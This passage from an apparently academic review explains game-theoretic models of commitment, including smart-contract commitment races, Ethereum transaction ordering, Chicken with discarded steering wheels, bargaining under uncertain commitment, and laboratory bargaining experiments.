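The Archduke could rescue the Countess because the Baron had to take the Archduke's commitment as given. Landis and Schwartzbach show what happens when a rescuer commits last. In their example, a threatener commits to leaving the outcome to a third player unless the target binds herself to make a concession. The third player can then choose a harsh result or a mild one. The target prefers the mild result to conceding, but would rather concede than suffer the harsh one. The third player likes the harsh result best and the target's concession least.

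If the third player commits first, he can promise to choose the mild result whenever the threatener makes this threat. The target would then refuse, leaving the threatener worse off than if he had left her alone, so he doesn't threaten her. If the third player commits last, the target has already decided. Once she has refused, the third player prefers the harsh result and has no reason to commit to the mild one. She foresees this and concedes, which is the worst outcome for the third player too.

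Landis and Schwartzbach prove a general version of this result. If an attack changes the outcome of a game, giving another player the ability to commit last never restores the original outcome. The added commitment may change the outcome in other ways, and can even give the attackers better opportunities.

### What decides who commits first

All these results take the order of commitments as given. Landis and Schwartzbach write that the order depends on the context and is sometimes random. A designer can find out whether a game is safe by testing every order, but this doesn't predict who will win an unsafe game. In these results, later committers also always know what earlier ones have done, so the coin game never ends in annihilation, whichever player goes first.

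This changes if the threatener has to commit without knowing whether the owner has locked the coin away. Suppose each player loses 1,000 from annihilation. Even if the owner is sure to see his contract before acting, he gains 1 if the coin is unlocked and loses 1,000 if it is locked, so he should commit only if the chance that she has locked it is below about 0.1%. Locking the coin without knowing what he has done never helps the owner, because an uncommitted threatener would let her keep it anyway.

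Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach mention contracts that must make the same cut whatever the other contracts contain. This is one way to represent such ignorance, but they don't solve any games of this kind. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) drops the order. Each player submits a rule for responding to the others' actions, and an outcome counts only if it agrees with every rule, which sometimes no outcome does. Suppose the coin's owner will keep it if and only if the threatener shows restraint, and he will show restraint if and only if she gives it up. All four combinations break one of these rules, so the model gives no outcome. If the players were ordered and each rule depended only on earlier choices, there would always be exactly one outcome.

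On a real blockchain, traders can pay to influence the order of transactions. Ethereum, a large blockchain that runs smart contracts, adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and its protocol selects a participant to propose each one. Most proposers leave the contents to specialist firms called builders. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026) reports that over 92.5% of blocks were made this way as of December 2025. *From Competition to Centralization* (2024) describes how traders pay builders for priority, while builders bid for the proposer's slot. Three builders produced 85.9% of blocks between January 2024 and April 2025, according to *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025).

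If the coin game were played there, each player would gain 1 by going first instead of second. Both would be willing to pay almost that much for the earlier position, so most of the coin's value could go to the builder and the proposer. A player could avoid a clash by writing a contract that cancels itself if the other player's contract is already in place. But if one player were known to leave out this clause, the other would have a reason to give way before either contract reached the chain.

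An upgrade called Glamsterdam will write the division between proposers and builders into Ethereum's protocol. According to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026), developers have not yet set a date for activating it on the main network.

Current blockchains may also be unable to run the contracts in these models. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, describe an attack on users of cryptocurrency exchanges. If waiting one block costs a user 10% of a trade's value, the next block's producer can normally charge at most 10%, because of competition from the following block. But the next producer can take the full value by committing to charge nothing unless all later producers commit to charging the full value. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that this producer commits first, and they don't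 think anyone could deploy the attack today, partly because blockchains support only a limited set of instructions.

*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler threat that relies on Ethereum's schedule. Participants vote for the newest block and earn part of their reward only if the next proposer includes their votes. That proposer can announce he will include only votes against the newest block, although he would lose fees by leaving out the others. If the voters comply, he can replace that block and take some of its profits, which would add about 56% to his own block reward. Each voter does at least as well by complying, but the attack fails if enough of them refuse together. Sarenche and colleagues propose letting the next group of voters certify which votes arrived on time, so that no single proposer controls the reward.

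## Two bargainers who commit at the same time

Most of the smart-contract models fix the order in which players commit, but the drivers in Chicken may have no such order. Suppose each driver can throw away his steering wheel before they set off, and must decide without seeing what the other does. Each then sees what the other did. If only one driver has thrown his wheel away, the other swerves. If both have, they crash. If neither has, they play ordinary Chicken.

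### Throwing away the wheel unseen

The numbers in this calculation come from the Chicken payoffs used earlier, not from a published model. A driver gets 4 for winning, 1 for yielding to a driver who goes straight, and 0 for a crash. The mixed equilibrium gives each driver an expected payoff of 2.

Let p be the probability that the other driver discards his wheel. Discarding yields an expected payoff of 4(1 − p), since it wins only if the other driver keeps his wheel. Keeping the wheel yields p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. The two are equal at p = 2/3, so in the symmetric equilibrium each driver discards his wheel two times out of three and has an expected payoff of 4/3. Both drivers discard their wheels and crash in 4/9 of games. Both keep their wheels in 1/9 of games, and a quarter of those games also end in a crash. The total crash risk is 4/9 + 1/36 = 17/36, or about 47%.

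Without the opportunity to commit, each driver's expected payoff would have been 2 and the crash risk would have been 25%. The opportunity makes both drivers worse off, although neither could do better by declining to use it.

Now suppose they get an earlier opportunity as well, and then one before that. If v is what each driver expects when both still have their wheels after the current stage, the same calculation gives

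p = (4 − v)/(5 − v) and v′ = 4/(5 − v),

where v′ is what each expects before the stage begins.

| Stages at which drivers can discard the wheel | Chance that each discards at the earliest stage | Expected payoff | Total crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | 1.33 | 47% |
| 2 | 73% | 1.09 | 56% |
| 3 | 74% | 1.02 | 59% |
| 4 | 75% | 1.01 | 60% |
| Limit | 75% | 1 | 60% |

The payoff can't fall below 1, because a driver who keeps his wheel and always swerves gets at least that much. With many stages, the race leaves the drivers with only the payoff of yielding, and most of the loss comes from the first couple of extra stages.

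There are also equilibria with no crashes. If driver A always discards his wheel at the earliest stage and driver B always keeps his, A gets 4 and B gets 1. B would crash if he also discarded his wheel, and A would get only 2 if he kept his. The reverse is also an equilibrium, and adding stages changes neither. But the drivers need some way to know which of these equilibria they are in, like the custom of ownership in Myerson's example. For two strangers in identical positions, the symmetric equilibrium is the more natural prediction.

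### Claiming a share of a pie

The drivers can only swerve or go straight, whereas people dividing something of value can ask for a little more or a little less. This might let them commit to compatible demands, but if both commit to accepting no less than 60% of a pie, they reach an impasse. Each such commitment is a threat to walk away from a deal that would benefit both sides.

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, formalised Schelling's account of bargaining. Each bargainer attempts to commit to a demand, and only afterwards learns how much he would lose by backing down. His commitment holds if he would lose a lot; otherwise he can give way. Both may therefore make large demands, each hoping that his own commitment will hold and the other's will fail. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, summarise the main result as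 follows: when attempts are unlikely enough to succeed, the only equilibrium is for both sides to make aggressive, incompatible demands.

A simplified version shows why. The pie is worth 1, and each attempt to commit holds with probability q, independently of the other. A bargainer whose attempt fails is flexible and accepts whatever a committed opponent leaves. Two flexible bargainers split the pie equally. Suppose both plan to commit to half, but one considers claiming everything. If his attempt holds, he gets the whole pie with probability 1 − q and nothing with probability q, whereas claiming half would give him half for certain. The larger claim is better on average if q is below 1/2. If q is above 1/2, the opponent's commitment holds too often for the larger claim to be worthwhile, so both can stay with half.

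Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008, *American Economic Review*) found that even a small cost of committing removes this protection. A bargainer who expects the other to claim half can stay flexible, receive the remaining half and avoid the cost. But if he stays flexible, the other bargainer would do better to claim everything.

Ellingsen and Miettinen eliminate strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. They first eliminate claims of half or less, because a flexible bargainer would get at least as much without the cost of committing. Every remaining claim is above half, so any two that hold are incompatible. Instead of claiming 70%, a bargainer could claim everything with probability 0.7 and otherwise stay flexible. If the opponent is flexible, a successful claim of 70% is worth 0.7, while the mixture is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If the opponent is committed,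 the 70% claim gets nothing and the mixture does no worse. The mixture also incurs the cost less often. The same reasoning eliminates every claim between half and the whole pie, so the bargainers either claim everything or stay flexible. Ellingsen and Miettinen get analogous results when committing has no cost if they also eliminate weakly dominated strategies.

With q = 0.8 and a negligible cost, this leaves the following game. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

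| | B tries to claim everything | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A tries to claim everything** | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| **A stays flexible** | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.50 |

If both try to commit, both succeed with probability q² = 0.64 and the pie is lost. They divide it in the other 36% of cases, so each gets 0.18 on average over all cases. Each does better by trying whatever the other does, because trying gives 0.18 rather than 0.10 if the other tries, and 0.90 rather than 0.50 if the other stays flexible. Both therefore try, although each would get more if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium, unlike Chicken.

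If an attempt costs more, between 0.08 and 0.40, it is worthwhile only against a flexible opponent. When the opponent is also trying, an attempt adds q(1 − q)/2 to a bargainer's payoff before costs, which is 0.08 here, compared with 0.40 when the opponent is flexible.

- If an attempt costs less than 0.08, both bargainers try and impasse follows 64% of the time.
- If it costs between 0.08 and 0.40, each wants to try only if the other probably won't, so they are back in Chicken. At a cost of 0.20, the symmetric equilibrium has each trying 62.5% of the time. Impasse has a probability of 25%, and each expects 0.25.
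- If it costs more than 0.40, neither tries and both get half.

When the commitment device costs 0.05, each bargainer expects to get only 0.13. Both would do better if it cost much more, because they would use it less.

When commitments are more reliable, the game becomes Chicken again even if they cost little. At q = 0.99, attempting to commit against an opponent who is also trying adds only about 0.005 to a bargainer's expected share, so a cost of 0.01 is enough to deter the attempt. If commitments never fail, three outcomes remain: one bargainer takes everything, the other does, or both claim everything with high probability. In the third case, at a cost of 0.01, each commits 98% of the time, they lose the pie in 96% of cases, and each expects a payoff of 0.01. In an earlier working paper, *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded that the only workable alternative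 to costly conflict was a strongly unequal authority relationship, in which one party gets all the surplus.

In these models, incompatible commitments destroy the pie for good. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let talks continue and commitments decay at random. The bargainers still start with incompatible commitments, but they wait until one decays and then agree, so they lose time instead of the whole pie. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the terms.

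### When today's split becomes tomorrow's default

Many bargainers meet repeatedly, and a concession in one negotiation becomes a precedent for the next. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, shows that this can lead both sides to commit to demanding half of what they are bargaining over.

In the model, two players bargain over a new pie in every period, without end. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to demanding at least half. Commitments never fail. If one player commits and the other is flexible, the committed player gets the share he demanded. If both commit to half, each gets half. Any other pair of commitments destroys that period's pie. If both are flexible, they use the default, which is the split from the last period in which they divided a pie. Players value each extra slice less than the one before, so an equal split produces the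 greatest total benefit.

Pei first considers a benchmark in which the default may change over time but the players can't influence it. The players then never commit to less than the whole pie, because Ellingsen and Miettinen's elimination argument applies to each period separately. For example, suppose that a share is worth its square root, so half the pie is worth 0.71 and the whole pie is worth 1. If the default is half and committing lowers a player's payoff by 0.01, then in the symmetric equilibrium each player commits to the whole pie about 97% of the time. Both commit in 93% of periods, which destroys the pie, and each player's average payoff is 0.02.

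Once the players' own agreements set the default, staying flexible puts a player's future income at risk. If his opponent claims everything, a flexible player loses that period's pie and his default share becomes zero, after which he can expect nothing in Pei's equilibria. A player who has committed to half also loses that period's pie, but the default does not change. Committing to half therefore protects his future income, even though it brings him no more today than staying flexible would against an opponent who also claims half.

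But the players can't commit to half every time. A player who was sure that the other would claim half would stay flexible to save the cost of committing. If one player always stayed flexible, the other would claim everything to capture the default. In Pei's equilibria, both players therefore choose at random among claiming half, staying flexible and claiming everything. Each has reason to protect himself by committing to half because the other rarely but sometimes claims everything, and each has reason to try claiming everything because the other occasionally stays flexible.

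In the square-root example, suppose committing lowers a player's payoff by 0.01 and each player values the next period 99% as much as the present one. Pei's equations then imply that each player commits to claiming half the pie 97.6% of the time, stays flexible 2.4% of the time, and claims everything only about once in 7,000 periods. The average payoff is 0.697, close to the 0.707 that each would get from splitting every pie equally with no deduction. As the players become more patient and the deduction shrinks, the probability of claiming half approaches 1.

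This result depends on the assumption that a concession today changes what happens tomorrow if neither side commits. Repetition alone doesn't produce it, since the players in the benchmark also meet in every period.

The result also doesn't rely on a threat to waste future pies if someone misbehaves. Pei requires the equilibria to be almost free of waste from every default, because players stuck punishing each other would have good reason to renegotiate. The result holds from any starting default that gives both players something. But Pei proves only that such equilibria exist. Wasteful ones also exist, so two players who expect each other to claim everything could still destroy most of their pies.

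### Demands that leave the other side room to retreat

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a claim to 60% is just as likely to meet resistance as a claim to 100%, so a bargainer gains nothing by asking for less. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, drops this assumption. Each player can back down from a demand, but the penalty for doing so grows with the size of the concession. An extreme demand therefore strengthens the other side's commitment, because an opponent who would be left with almost nothing after the penalty won't back down.

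In every round, the two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the pie, each player gets what he asked for. If they exceed it, each player decides whether to stick to his demand or accept what the other has left him. In the simplest version, a player who accepts incurs a penalty of k times the amount by which the demands exceed the pie. If both stick, they start a new round, and the delay reduces the value of any eventual agreement.

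Suppose k is 1 for both players, each round of delay reduces the pie's value by 10%, and they are about to divide the pie 90–10. The player who would get 10% can raise her demand to 13%, which brings the two demands to 103% of the pie.

| | If this player accepts | If both stick and then agree on 90–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Player with 90% | 87 − 3 = 84 | 81 |
| Player with 10% | 10 − 3 = 7 | 9 |

She will hold out and he will accept, because a round's delay would lose him nine points and her only one. She therefore gets 13%, and the 90–10 split does not last. At an equal split, both players would lose the same amount from a delay, so neither can win a concession this way.

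Dutta calculates which splits can survive. The sharpest result is for players who know each other well and would never stay in an equilibrium if another they might play were better for both. They agree at once. If their shares are z₁ and z₂, their discount factors (the weight each puts on the next round relative to this one) are δ₁ and δ₂, and their costs of retreating are k₁ and k₂, a split is possible exactly when

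(1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₂) × k₂/(1 + k₁) ≤ z₂/z₁ ≤ (1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₂) × (1 + k₂)/k₁.

If the players are equally patient and both have k = 1, either may get anything from a third to two-thirds of the pie. If both have k = 9, the range shrinks to between 47% and 53%. As the cost of retreating becomes very high for both, only one split remains, which divides the pie in proportion to those costs, adjusted for patience. With equal patience, a player whose retreat costs twice as much as the other's gets two-thirds. This supports Schelling's claim that a bargainer gains from being unable to give way, though here the bargainer gets a better compromise rather than the whole pie.

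Strangers may do worse. Dutta also studies equilibria in which demands depend only on how many rounds have passed. In these, the players can start with extreme demands, soften them over time and agree late. If both have k = 3 and the pie shrinks by 10% per round, they may go eight rounds without agreement and then equally split what is left, which is 43% of the original pie. Dutta proves that the delay has an upper limit.

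Being able to back down doesn't always prevent impasse. Players in Crawford's model can also back down, but when they make their demands, they don't yet know what backing down will cost them. Dutta's players know both players' costs from the start, so each can work out which demands the other will resist.

### More than two parties

Adding more bargainers makes matters worse if all of them must agree. Miettinen and Vanberg study groups of three or more. In each round, every member may try to commit to a minimum share, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. A randomly chosen member then proposes a division. Commitments last one round, so members can try to commit again after a failed vote.

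Under a unanimity rule, there is always an equilibrium in which every member tries to commit to the largest claim that could succeed if all the other attempts failed. With three members and a chance of q = 0.8 that each attempt succeeds, a deal is possible only if at least two attempts fail, which happens in about 10% of rounds. If the pie loses 10% of its value with each round of delay, each member claims 68% of it but expects only 18%, compared with a third if they agreed at once. With ten members and the same q, the chance of agreement in any round is about one in 240,000.

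For three members, there is also an efficient equilibrium, in which everyone commits to asking for a third, if q is at least √(2/5), or about 63%. The threshold comes from weighing what a member whose own attempt holds would gain and lose by asking for slightly more, namely the extra amount that becomes available if one of the other attempts fails.

- If both of the other attempts hold, which has probability q², he prevents a deal and loses that amount.
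- If at least one of them fails and someone else is the proposer, he gains it. This has probability (2/3)(1 − q²). When he is the proposer himself, he would have collected the amount anyway.

A member therefore gains nothing from a greedy claim if q² ≥ (2/3)(1 − q²), which simplifies to q² ≥ 2/5. As in the two-person version without costs, reliable commitments make moderation easier to sustain because a greedy claim is more likely to cause a clash. The threshold rises with the number of members, so larger groups need more reliable commitments to avoid delay.

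The problem disappears under majority rule. In a group of three, a proposer needs only one other vote and will leave out whichever of the other two members has committed to the larger share. Those two each have reason to commit to slightly less than the other, until neither commits to a share worth having. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that the same happens under every rule short of unanimity, even one that requires all but one of the members to agree.

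Agreement is then immediate, but the division can be very unequal. If there are three members and delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%, the proposer gets 70%, one member gets 30% and the other gets nothing. Two bargainers can't use this remedy, because each has a veto.

### A laboratory test

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) report an experiment in which both sides could commit at the same time. They recruited 288 students at the University of Jena in Germany. In each of 16 rounds, every student had a new partner with whom to divide €12. One of them, the proposer, offered a division, and the other, the responder, set the smallest amount she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

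The students played one of three versions, with 96 students in each. In the first, nobody could commit. In the second, the responder could first commit to rejecting any offer below an amount she chose, and the proposer saw this before making an offer. In the third, both committed at the same time, saw each other's commitments and then bargained over whatever division was still possible.

When both sides can commit, any two demands that add up to €12 and leave the proposer at least €2 form an equilibrium. But the proposer has a good reason to stay flexible. If he waits to see the responder's demand and then offers exactly that amount, he is never worse off and avoids the risk of a clash. If the responder expects this, she should commit to €10. Miettinen and Perea, in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, derive a smaller advantage for the responder when bargainers take turns making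 offers and pay small commitment costs that rise with the share claimed. In the limiting case, if each puts 90% as much weight on the next round as on the present one, the responder to the opening offer gets about 53% of the pie, which is what the opening proposer would get without commitments.

None of the students playing as responders committed to €10 in either version. When both sides could commit, proposers did so too, and by the later rounds almost all commitments on both sides were for €5 or €6. In the final round, proposers' and responders' commitments did not differ significantly, and clashes had almost disappeared. By then, the agreement rate was about 26 percentage points higher than in the ordinary version, and responders earned about €2.40 more. Proposers' earnings were not significantly different.

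Chlaß and Miettinen consider several explanations. A dislike of unequal payoffs could explain an even split, but it should also have restrained the proposers in the ordinary version, who made much more aggressive demands. Random mistakes could explain some commitments by proposers, but not why both sides settled so firmly on an equal split. Chlaß and Miettinen prefer two other explanations. People may reciprocate when an opponent leaves them good options, or they may care about both sides having equal opportunities. Answers to a questionnaire on moral reasoning gave some support to the second explanation.

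The experiment is encouraging about simultaneous commitment, but its conditions were favourable. Commitments were free and never failed, and in that case claiming half can be each side's best response to the other claiming half, even in the simplest model. Even in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, impasse isn't inevitable when commitments are certain to hold, because one side may take everything instead. The students also had an obvious focal point in €6 each, and they needed practice to make full use of it. Agreement became more common over the rounds, but people in a single high-stakes confrontation would have no such practice.

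Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders chose both the minimum offer they would accept and a penalty for backing down from it. Proposers could commit too, and the experimenters varied whether responders learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own. In theory, this information should greatly affect responders' commitments, because a responder who knows that the proposer is already committed can avoid a clash by asking for less. In the experiment, responders made much the same commitments with or without the information.

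## Bargainers who cannot tell whether the other is committed

The students in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment saw each other's commitments before they bargained. But in many real disputes, neither side can tell whether the other is unable to give way or only claims to be. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models this uncertainty. In the model, flexible players imitate committed ones and wait for each other to give up, which mainly causes delay and only occasionally a permanent impasse.

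### Pretending to be committed

Suppose a sister and brother inherit an estate, and neither receives anything until they agree how to divide it. Each demands 60%. Each has a 10% chance of being committed, which means never accepting less than they demanded, and is otherwise flexible. Each knows whether they are committed themselves, but not whether the other is.

If flexible siblings always proposed an equal split, a demand for 60% would prove that the sibling making it was committed. The other sibling, if flexible, would then accept 40% immediately, since holding out against a committed sibling achieves nothing. But this would give flexible siblings a reason to demand 60% too. Once they do, the demand no longer proves commitment, and the other sibling has a reason to wait rather than accept immediately.

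A flexible sister might prefer to offer a compromise. But a committed sister would never do this, so her brother learns from the offer that she is flexible, while she still doesn't know whether he is. If he refuses for long enough, she will become almost certain that he is committed and will give in. A flexible brother who is close to that point will hold out until he reaches it, so she has no reason to wait that long. The same reasoning applies to every earlier moment, so she gives in almost at once. Myerson worked out this argument in a 1991 textbook for the case in which only one side might be committed. Abreu and Gul extended it to both sides and proved that, when offers can follow each other quickly, revealing flexibility amounts to accepting the other side's demand.

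Each flexible sibling then has to decide only how long to hold out before yielding. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by waiting and the first to give up gets the smaller share.

### How fast each side yields

Neither sibling can plan to yield at a predictable time. If the brother knew that his sister would yield next Tuesday, he would wait until then, so she would do better to yield today. In equilibrium, each yields at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between yielding now and waiting a little longer.

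Players i and j demand aᵢ and aⱼ. Player j's impatience, rⱼ, is the yearly rate at which delay reduces a payment's value to him. If j yields now, he gets 1 − aᵢ. Suppose he instead waits for a short time dt.

- The delay costs him rⱼ(1 − aᵢ)dt.
- If i yields at rate λᵢ, there is a probability λᵢdt that she does so during this time. He then gets aⱼ instead of 1 − aᵢ, a gain of aᵢ + aⱼ − 1.

He is indifferent when the expected gain equals the cost, so

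λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − aᵢ)/(aᵢ + aⱼ − 1).

Player i yields at a rate that depends on player j's impatience, not her own, because her rate must leave him indifferent between waiting and yielding.

If both siblings have an impatience of 10% a year, each yields at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 a year, or a little under 2% a month. This is the rate from the other sibling's perspective, which includes the chance that the first is committed and will never yield. The longer a sibling holds out, the more likely they are to be committed.

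| Years since the demands | Chance that a given sibling has not yielded | Chance that a sibling who has not yielded is committed | Chance that the standoff continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 15% | 45% |
| 5 | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| 10 | 14% | 74% | 2% |
| 11.5 | 10% | 100% | 1% |

After about 11.5 years, any flexible sibling has yielded. In general, this time is −ln(z)/λ, where z is the initial chance that a player is committed, and here it is 2.303/0.2 = 11.5. Most standoffs end much sooner, half of them within 21 months. In the remaining 1%, both siblings are committed and never agree.

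A flexible sibling expects a payoff of 0.4, the same as from yielding immediately, and in equilibrium waiting is worth no more. An equal split on the first day would give each of them 0.5. Together they lose about 20% of the estate's value. Permanent disagreement accounts for one percentage point of this loss, and delay accounts for the rest.

### Which side yields at once

When the siblings differ, one of them may have to yield at the start, because they must become certain of each other's commitment at the same moment. Suppose the brother became certain that his sister was committed while she still had doubts about him. If he were flexible, he would yield at that moment, so she would stop yielding just before it and wait for him to give in. The steady rates in the formula would then no longer hold.

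If nobody yielded at the start, player i would have to hold out until Tᵢ = −ln(zᵢ)/λᵢ to convince the other side that she is committed. The player who needs longer is the weaker one. To make the two times equal, the weaker player yields immediately with probability 1 − zᵢe^(λᵢT), where T is the shorter time. If she doesn't yield then, the other side has more reason to think she is committed.

Each row below changes one fact about the brother and leaves everything else as before. The payoffs are those of flexible siblings.

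| The brother | Longest possible wait before the last flexible sibling yields | Chance that he yields at once | Sister's payoff | Brother's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as his sister | 11.5 years | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5% likely to be committed | 11.5 years | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Impatience of 20% a year | 5.8 years | 68% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Demands 70% | 17.3 years | 44% | 0.43 | 0.40 |

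Greater impatience hurts the brother indirectly. His sister must yield twice as fast to make waiting worthwhile for him, so if she doesn't yield, he concludes sooner that she is committed. A greedier demand also weakens him. His sister has less to gain by accepting it, so he can yield more slowly and still keep her waiting, but his refusals are then weaker evidence that he is committed.

Abreu and Gul prove that a player who is far more patient than her opponent can get the largest share that any committed type on her side would demand, unless her opponent really is committed. The same is true if her opponent's chance of being committed is close to zero while hers is not.

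They also allow committed types with many different demands, so a flexible player has to choose which one to imitate. Popular demands are less convincing evidence of commitment. If 5% of people are committed to demanding 80% and every flexible person demands it too, someone who asks for 80% may have only about a 5% chance of being committed. A rarer demand would be much better evidence. In equilibrium, all the demands that flexible players imitate have the same expected payoff.

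### Committing first when nobody can see it

The race between the two drivers ends as soon as each sees whether the other has thrown away the steering wheel. In Abreu and Gul's model, announcing a demand settles much less, because the other side can't tell whether the bargainer is really committed to it. In this example, a sister who demands 60% an hour before her brother makes his demand gains nothing by going first.

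She would gain by producing evidence that she cannot give way. If she raised her apparent chance of being committed from 10% to 20% and he did nothing, he would yield at once half the time, and her payoff would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. If he then produced equally good evidence, both payoffs would return to 0.4. If the higher figures were also accurate, the chance of permanent disagreement would rise from 1% to 4%. The siblings therefore still have a reason to compete, but over who looks more likely to be committed. A government that wants kidnappers to think it will never pay a ransom has a similar motive.

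The details of the bargaining procedure also matter much less. Abreu and Gul compare their model with one that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, in which two flexible players alternate offers and know each other to be flexible. In that model, if one player takes two seconds to make a new offer after refusing and the other takes one, the slower player gets only about a third of what they are dividing, even though neither much minds waiting a few seconds. When either player might be committed, such differences have no effect once both can make offers frequently. The order in which they first state their demands can matter if they have several to choose from, but this effect disappears as committed players become rare.

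### When committed types are rare

In the siblings' case, the delay remains even if the chance that each is committed falls from 10% to 0.1%. The longest possible wait for a flexible sibling rises from 11.5 to 34.5 years. Each still yields at a rate of 0.2 a year, and half of the standoffs still last more than 21 months. A flexible sibling still expects 0.4 of the estate, so even this small doubt about each other loses them a fifth of it.

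This depends on the two bargainers being exactly alike and having only one demand to imitate. Suppose again that the brother demands 70% and his sister 60%, and that both are equally impatient and have the same chance z of being committed. The probability that he does not yield at once is then z^(1/4).

- At z = 10%, he yields at once 44% of the time.
- At z = 0.01%, he does so 90% of the time.
- At z = one in 100 million, he does so 99% of the time.

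Abreu and Gul prove that delay vanishes in this way if r₁/(1 − a₁) differs from r₂/(1 − a₂) for every pair of demands that committed types might make, and if neither side's chance of being committed falls much faster than the other's. The economists Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel had found that delay persists in a symmetric model, which Abreu and Gul show is an exception.

If committed types make a wide range of demands, the model also predicts the terms of the agreement. When the players are equally patient, the one who demands slightly less wins almost immediately, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both demand half. When their patience differs, their shares are inversely proportional to their impatience, so a player who is twice as impatient as the other gets a third. In both cases they reach an efficient compromise. But as the example shows, committed types may have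 to be extraordinarily rare before most of the delay disappears, and Abreu and Gul remark that in many settings the chance of meeting one is not vanishingly small.

Shinsuke Kambe obtained a similar result in a 1994 model that is closer to Schelling's idea of commitment. His bargainers first choose their demands, and each then has a small chance of becoming unable to abandon the demand. As that chance approaches zero, they choose nearly compatible demands, and their shares again depend on their patience. Crawford's players also learn whether they can back down only after making their demands, but they tend to start with incompatible ones.

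### Committed people who choose their demands

In Abreu and Gul's model, a committed type has no choice about what to demand. But people who know they won't be able to back down may choose their position more carefully. In Sanktjohanser's *Optimally Stubborn* (2025), both sides state their demands at the same time, and players who know they are stubborn choose theirs strategically but can never yield afterwards.

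There is then no longer a single predicted outcome. In one of Sanktjohanser's equilibria, each player has a 10% chance of being stubborn, and both types choose at random between demanding a third and demanding 80%. If both ask for a third, they agree immediately and split the pie equally. If one asks for 80% and the other for a third, the one asking for 80% yields at once about 72% of the time. Flexible players have an expected payoff of 0.37, which would rise only to 0.41 even if stubborn players became vanishingly rare. They can't do better by demanding something else, because the other side would take any unexpected demand as proof of flexibility and refuse to yield. Sanktjohanser shows that other pairs of demands can produce any payoff between zero and half as stubborn players become rare.

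In other equilibria the two types behave differently, and the stubborn players ask for less. Suppose half of all players are stubborn and demand a third, while flexible players demand 80%. A flexible player who meets a stubborn one yields immediately and receives the remaining two-thirds. A stubborn player keeps to a third because if he demanded 80%, he would get nothing on meeting another stubborn player. Delays occur only between two flexible players, since both have asked for 80%. A long refusal therefore shows that neither side is committed, whereas in Abreu and Gul's model it suggests that someone is.

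In symmetric equilibria where nearly everyone is stubborn, bargainers either split equally at once or delay so long that both payoffs approach zero. Sanktjohanser cites Backus and colleagues (2020), who found that a substantial share of negotiations on eBay's Best Offer system ended in disagreement after a delay. This is hard to explain if stubborn people are rare, because permanent disagreement then requires two of them to meet.

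The range of equilibria can narrow if some people insist on exactly half regardless of strategy. As stubborn and committed players become rare, the equilibria in which both types make the same demands all converge on an equal split. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people who cannot back down chose their position for advantage or would have held it anyway.

### Experiments with players who never yield

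These models are difficult to test on ordinary negotiations because researchers can't observe who was really committed or what the other side believed. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, dealt with this by comparing laboratory bargaining with and without computer players programmed never to yield. Each side stated a demand. If the demands were incompatible, the two sides entered a war of attrition, in which they repeatedly chose between insisting and giving in. Some versions of the experiment restricted the demands that people could make. Embrey and colleagues paid their subjects in lottery chances, a method intended to remove the effect of different attitudes to risk.

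Subjects imitated the obstinate computer players, as the theory predicts. They made high demands substantially more often when the computer players were present, and more often still when the experimenters also restricted the available demands. But subjects made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicts, and their conflicts lasted longer.

Some subjects instead opened by claiming only a third. Embrey and colleagues attributed this to a wish to avoid conflict. Such a low opening claim is a puzzle for the theory because a flexible player could ask for more and give in a moment later if the other side turned out to want two-thirds.

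Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, used a less restricted form of bargaining. Their 392 subjects in Oslo and Copenhagen played 2,180 games in which they took turns making offers and could change their demands. The amount they were dividing shrank by 10% after each round. In some versions, subjects knew in advance that they had a 25% chance of meeting a computer player that always demanded 70%.

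In some versions, the experimenters also tested a possible remedy: either side could end the bargaining, and each would then get a third of the current pie. Compte and Jehiel had shown that such an option can remove the reason to imitate a committed player. Someone who believes a demand for 70% is final will take a third rather than accept 30%, so a flexible player gains nothing by pretending to be committed to that demand.

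With computer players present, the option reduced the share of opening demands that were for 70% from 45% to 13%. In games between two people, the average delay fell from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. These figures leave out each subject's first three games, to allow for learning.

The option prevented long standoffs but reduced the players' overall losses very little. They lost 11% of the pie on average, only two percentage points less than without the option, and the difference was not statistically significant. In games with the option that ended in agreement, the loss was 2%. Players often used the option to end the bargaining even when the offer in front of them was worth more than a third and would have left them better off, apparently because they disliked unequal terms.

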